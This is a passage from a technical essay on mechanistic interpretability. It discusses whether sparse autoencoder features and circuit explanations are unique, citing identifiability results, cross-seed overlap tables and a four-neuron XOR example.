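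$$\|Dv\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\| \quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

Features that are nearly perpendicular to one another meet this condition for small k.

To recover the dictionary as well, we need varied data. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, we can't tell them apart. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) assumes that features occur in enough different combinations and that their strengths vary freely. It also requires a version of the condition above, but only for combinations of features that occur in the data. Under these conditions, two autoencoders that reconstruct the activations well have nearly the same features and strengths, up to order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

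They then brought the standard TopK autoencoder closer to these conditions in three stages. They first allowed negative strengths, then penalized features that are far from perpendicular, and finally used an encoder that refines the strengths in five steps. Each dictionary had 4,096 features, of which 40 could be active at a time. The table shows the overlap between the features that two training runs activate for the same input, again calculated as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

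| | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (image model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On synthetic data made of sums of 40 features, the full version recovered almost the same features every time. On real activations, it was less consistent than the standard autoencoder, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training it. The theorem may also have little bearing on this case, because it requires a small reconstruction error, and the error was 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data. Real activations also may not be sums of a few features.

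*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more optimistic result about uniqueness. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M true features, and that the data contain rich examples of every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of size M that describes every activation exactly, using at most K features at a time, contains the true features, possibly in a different order. A smaller dictionary can describe every activation exactly only if some activations need at least 2K of its features.

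They also prove that dictionaries too small to hold all the true features learn the most common ones first, provided the number of active features is right. This would explain why autoencoders differ but still share many features. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was usually 0% and never above 15%.

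These results are compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, because the most frequently active features in their study also tended to recur, while the rarest did not. The results support the theory's predictions, but they don't show that a complete list of true features exists.

### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on more activations makes features more reproducible, in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of autoencoder on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means a feature's detecting and adding vectors both pair with the same feature in the reference, and "close match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that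 limits the number of active features per batch.

| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: close match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2.2% of the BatchTopK features had a close match. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its individual features become reproducible.

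These figures may overstate how reproducible features are across random seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders. This would be very unlikely if the autoencoders had started from independent random weights.

More data can't single out one of several equally good dictionaries, just as it can't single out an unidentified parameter. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features, but their proof assumes that the best possible dictionary is unique and that training finds it.

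### Why identifiable weights do not help

The weights of the four-neuron XOR network are identifiable from its function over all real inputs, up to the order and scale of the neurons. That function has creases along the lines x + y = 0, x + y = 1 and x = y. The crease at x = y requires two neurons that are active on opposite sides, because a single neuron there would add a linear term in x − y that the others cannot cancel. That leaves one neuron for each of the other two lines, and switching the side on which either or both of these neurons are active would add a term in x + y. Although its weights are identifiable, the network has two perfect circuits with different algorithms.

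Our analysis allows many subnetworks to count as explanations, even if the network's weights are unique. We consider only four inputs, round the output to true or false, and accept any circuit that gives the right answers.

The same applies to sparse autoencoders. In the experiments with different seeds, the language model's weights stayed the same and only the autoencoder changed. An autoencoder is itself a neural network, but uniqueness theorems for its weights would not help either, because two training runs produce autoencoders that compute different functions.

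### Does an explanation need to be unique?

One reply is that several explanations can be true together. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. In the four-neuron network, both pairs of neurons contribute to the answer. The NAND and NOR readings of a neuron are also compatible if its activation falls as more inputs are 1, since each is a coarse description of the same behaviour.

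Méloux and colleagues count such explanations as conflicting because they answer the same question in the same terms. Those who call them compatible have to give up the idea that a behaviour has a single circuit. They also can't assume that disabling a circuit will stop the behaviour, because the network still computes XOR if we remove neurons 1 and 2.

Others argue that an explanation only has to help us predict and control the network. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that a feature can be useful for control even if its explanation of the model's computation is wrong. They describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which changing activations along one direction changed the model's answer, but through a route the model doesn't normally use.

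On this reply, an explanation can succeed without describing what the network actually does, which matters most for unfamiliar inputs. At (2, 0), neurons 1 and 2 alone return 0, while neurons 3 and 4 alone return 2, as does the full network. The two explanations were equally good on the original four inputs, but only the second matches the network here.

If explanations are judged by their practical use, they also have to be compared with simpler tools. In a benchmark on steering a model's output language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a method that uses average activations directly and 42.3 for its counterpart that uses autoencoder features. The two methods changed different layers, so the features may not be the only reason for the gap.

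A third option is to set stricter criteria for explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists faithfulness (the circuit reproduces the behaviour), completeness (it includes everything the network uses for that behaviour) and minimality (it contains nothing unnecessary). In the four-neuron network, the two pairs are the same size, so minimality doesn't favour either. Neither is complete, because each leaves out neurons that contribute to the answer. Only the full network is complete, but it is not the smallest circuit that computes XOR. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, preferring simpler or sparser explanations also left more than one.

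Stricter criteria can also leave us with no explanation. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the interchange test, is all-or-nothing, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to apply to partial or imperfect explanations. Explanations of large models are usually partial or imperfect. If we choose criteria to get a unique answer, the answer also depends partly on that choice, as it does when we allow only linear maps.

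*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends presenting a sparse autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how stable they are across random seeds. It also describes a more drastic approach, which fine-tunes the language model together with the autoencoder and forces the features to be nearly perpendicular. Each activation then has a unique decomposition, but it describes the fine-tuned model, and the original model may work differently.
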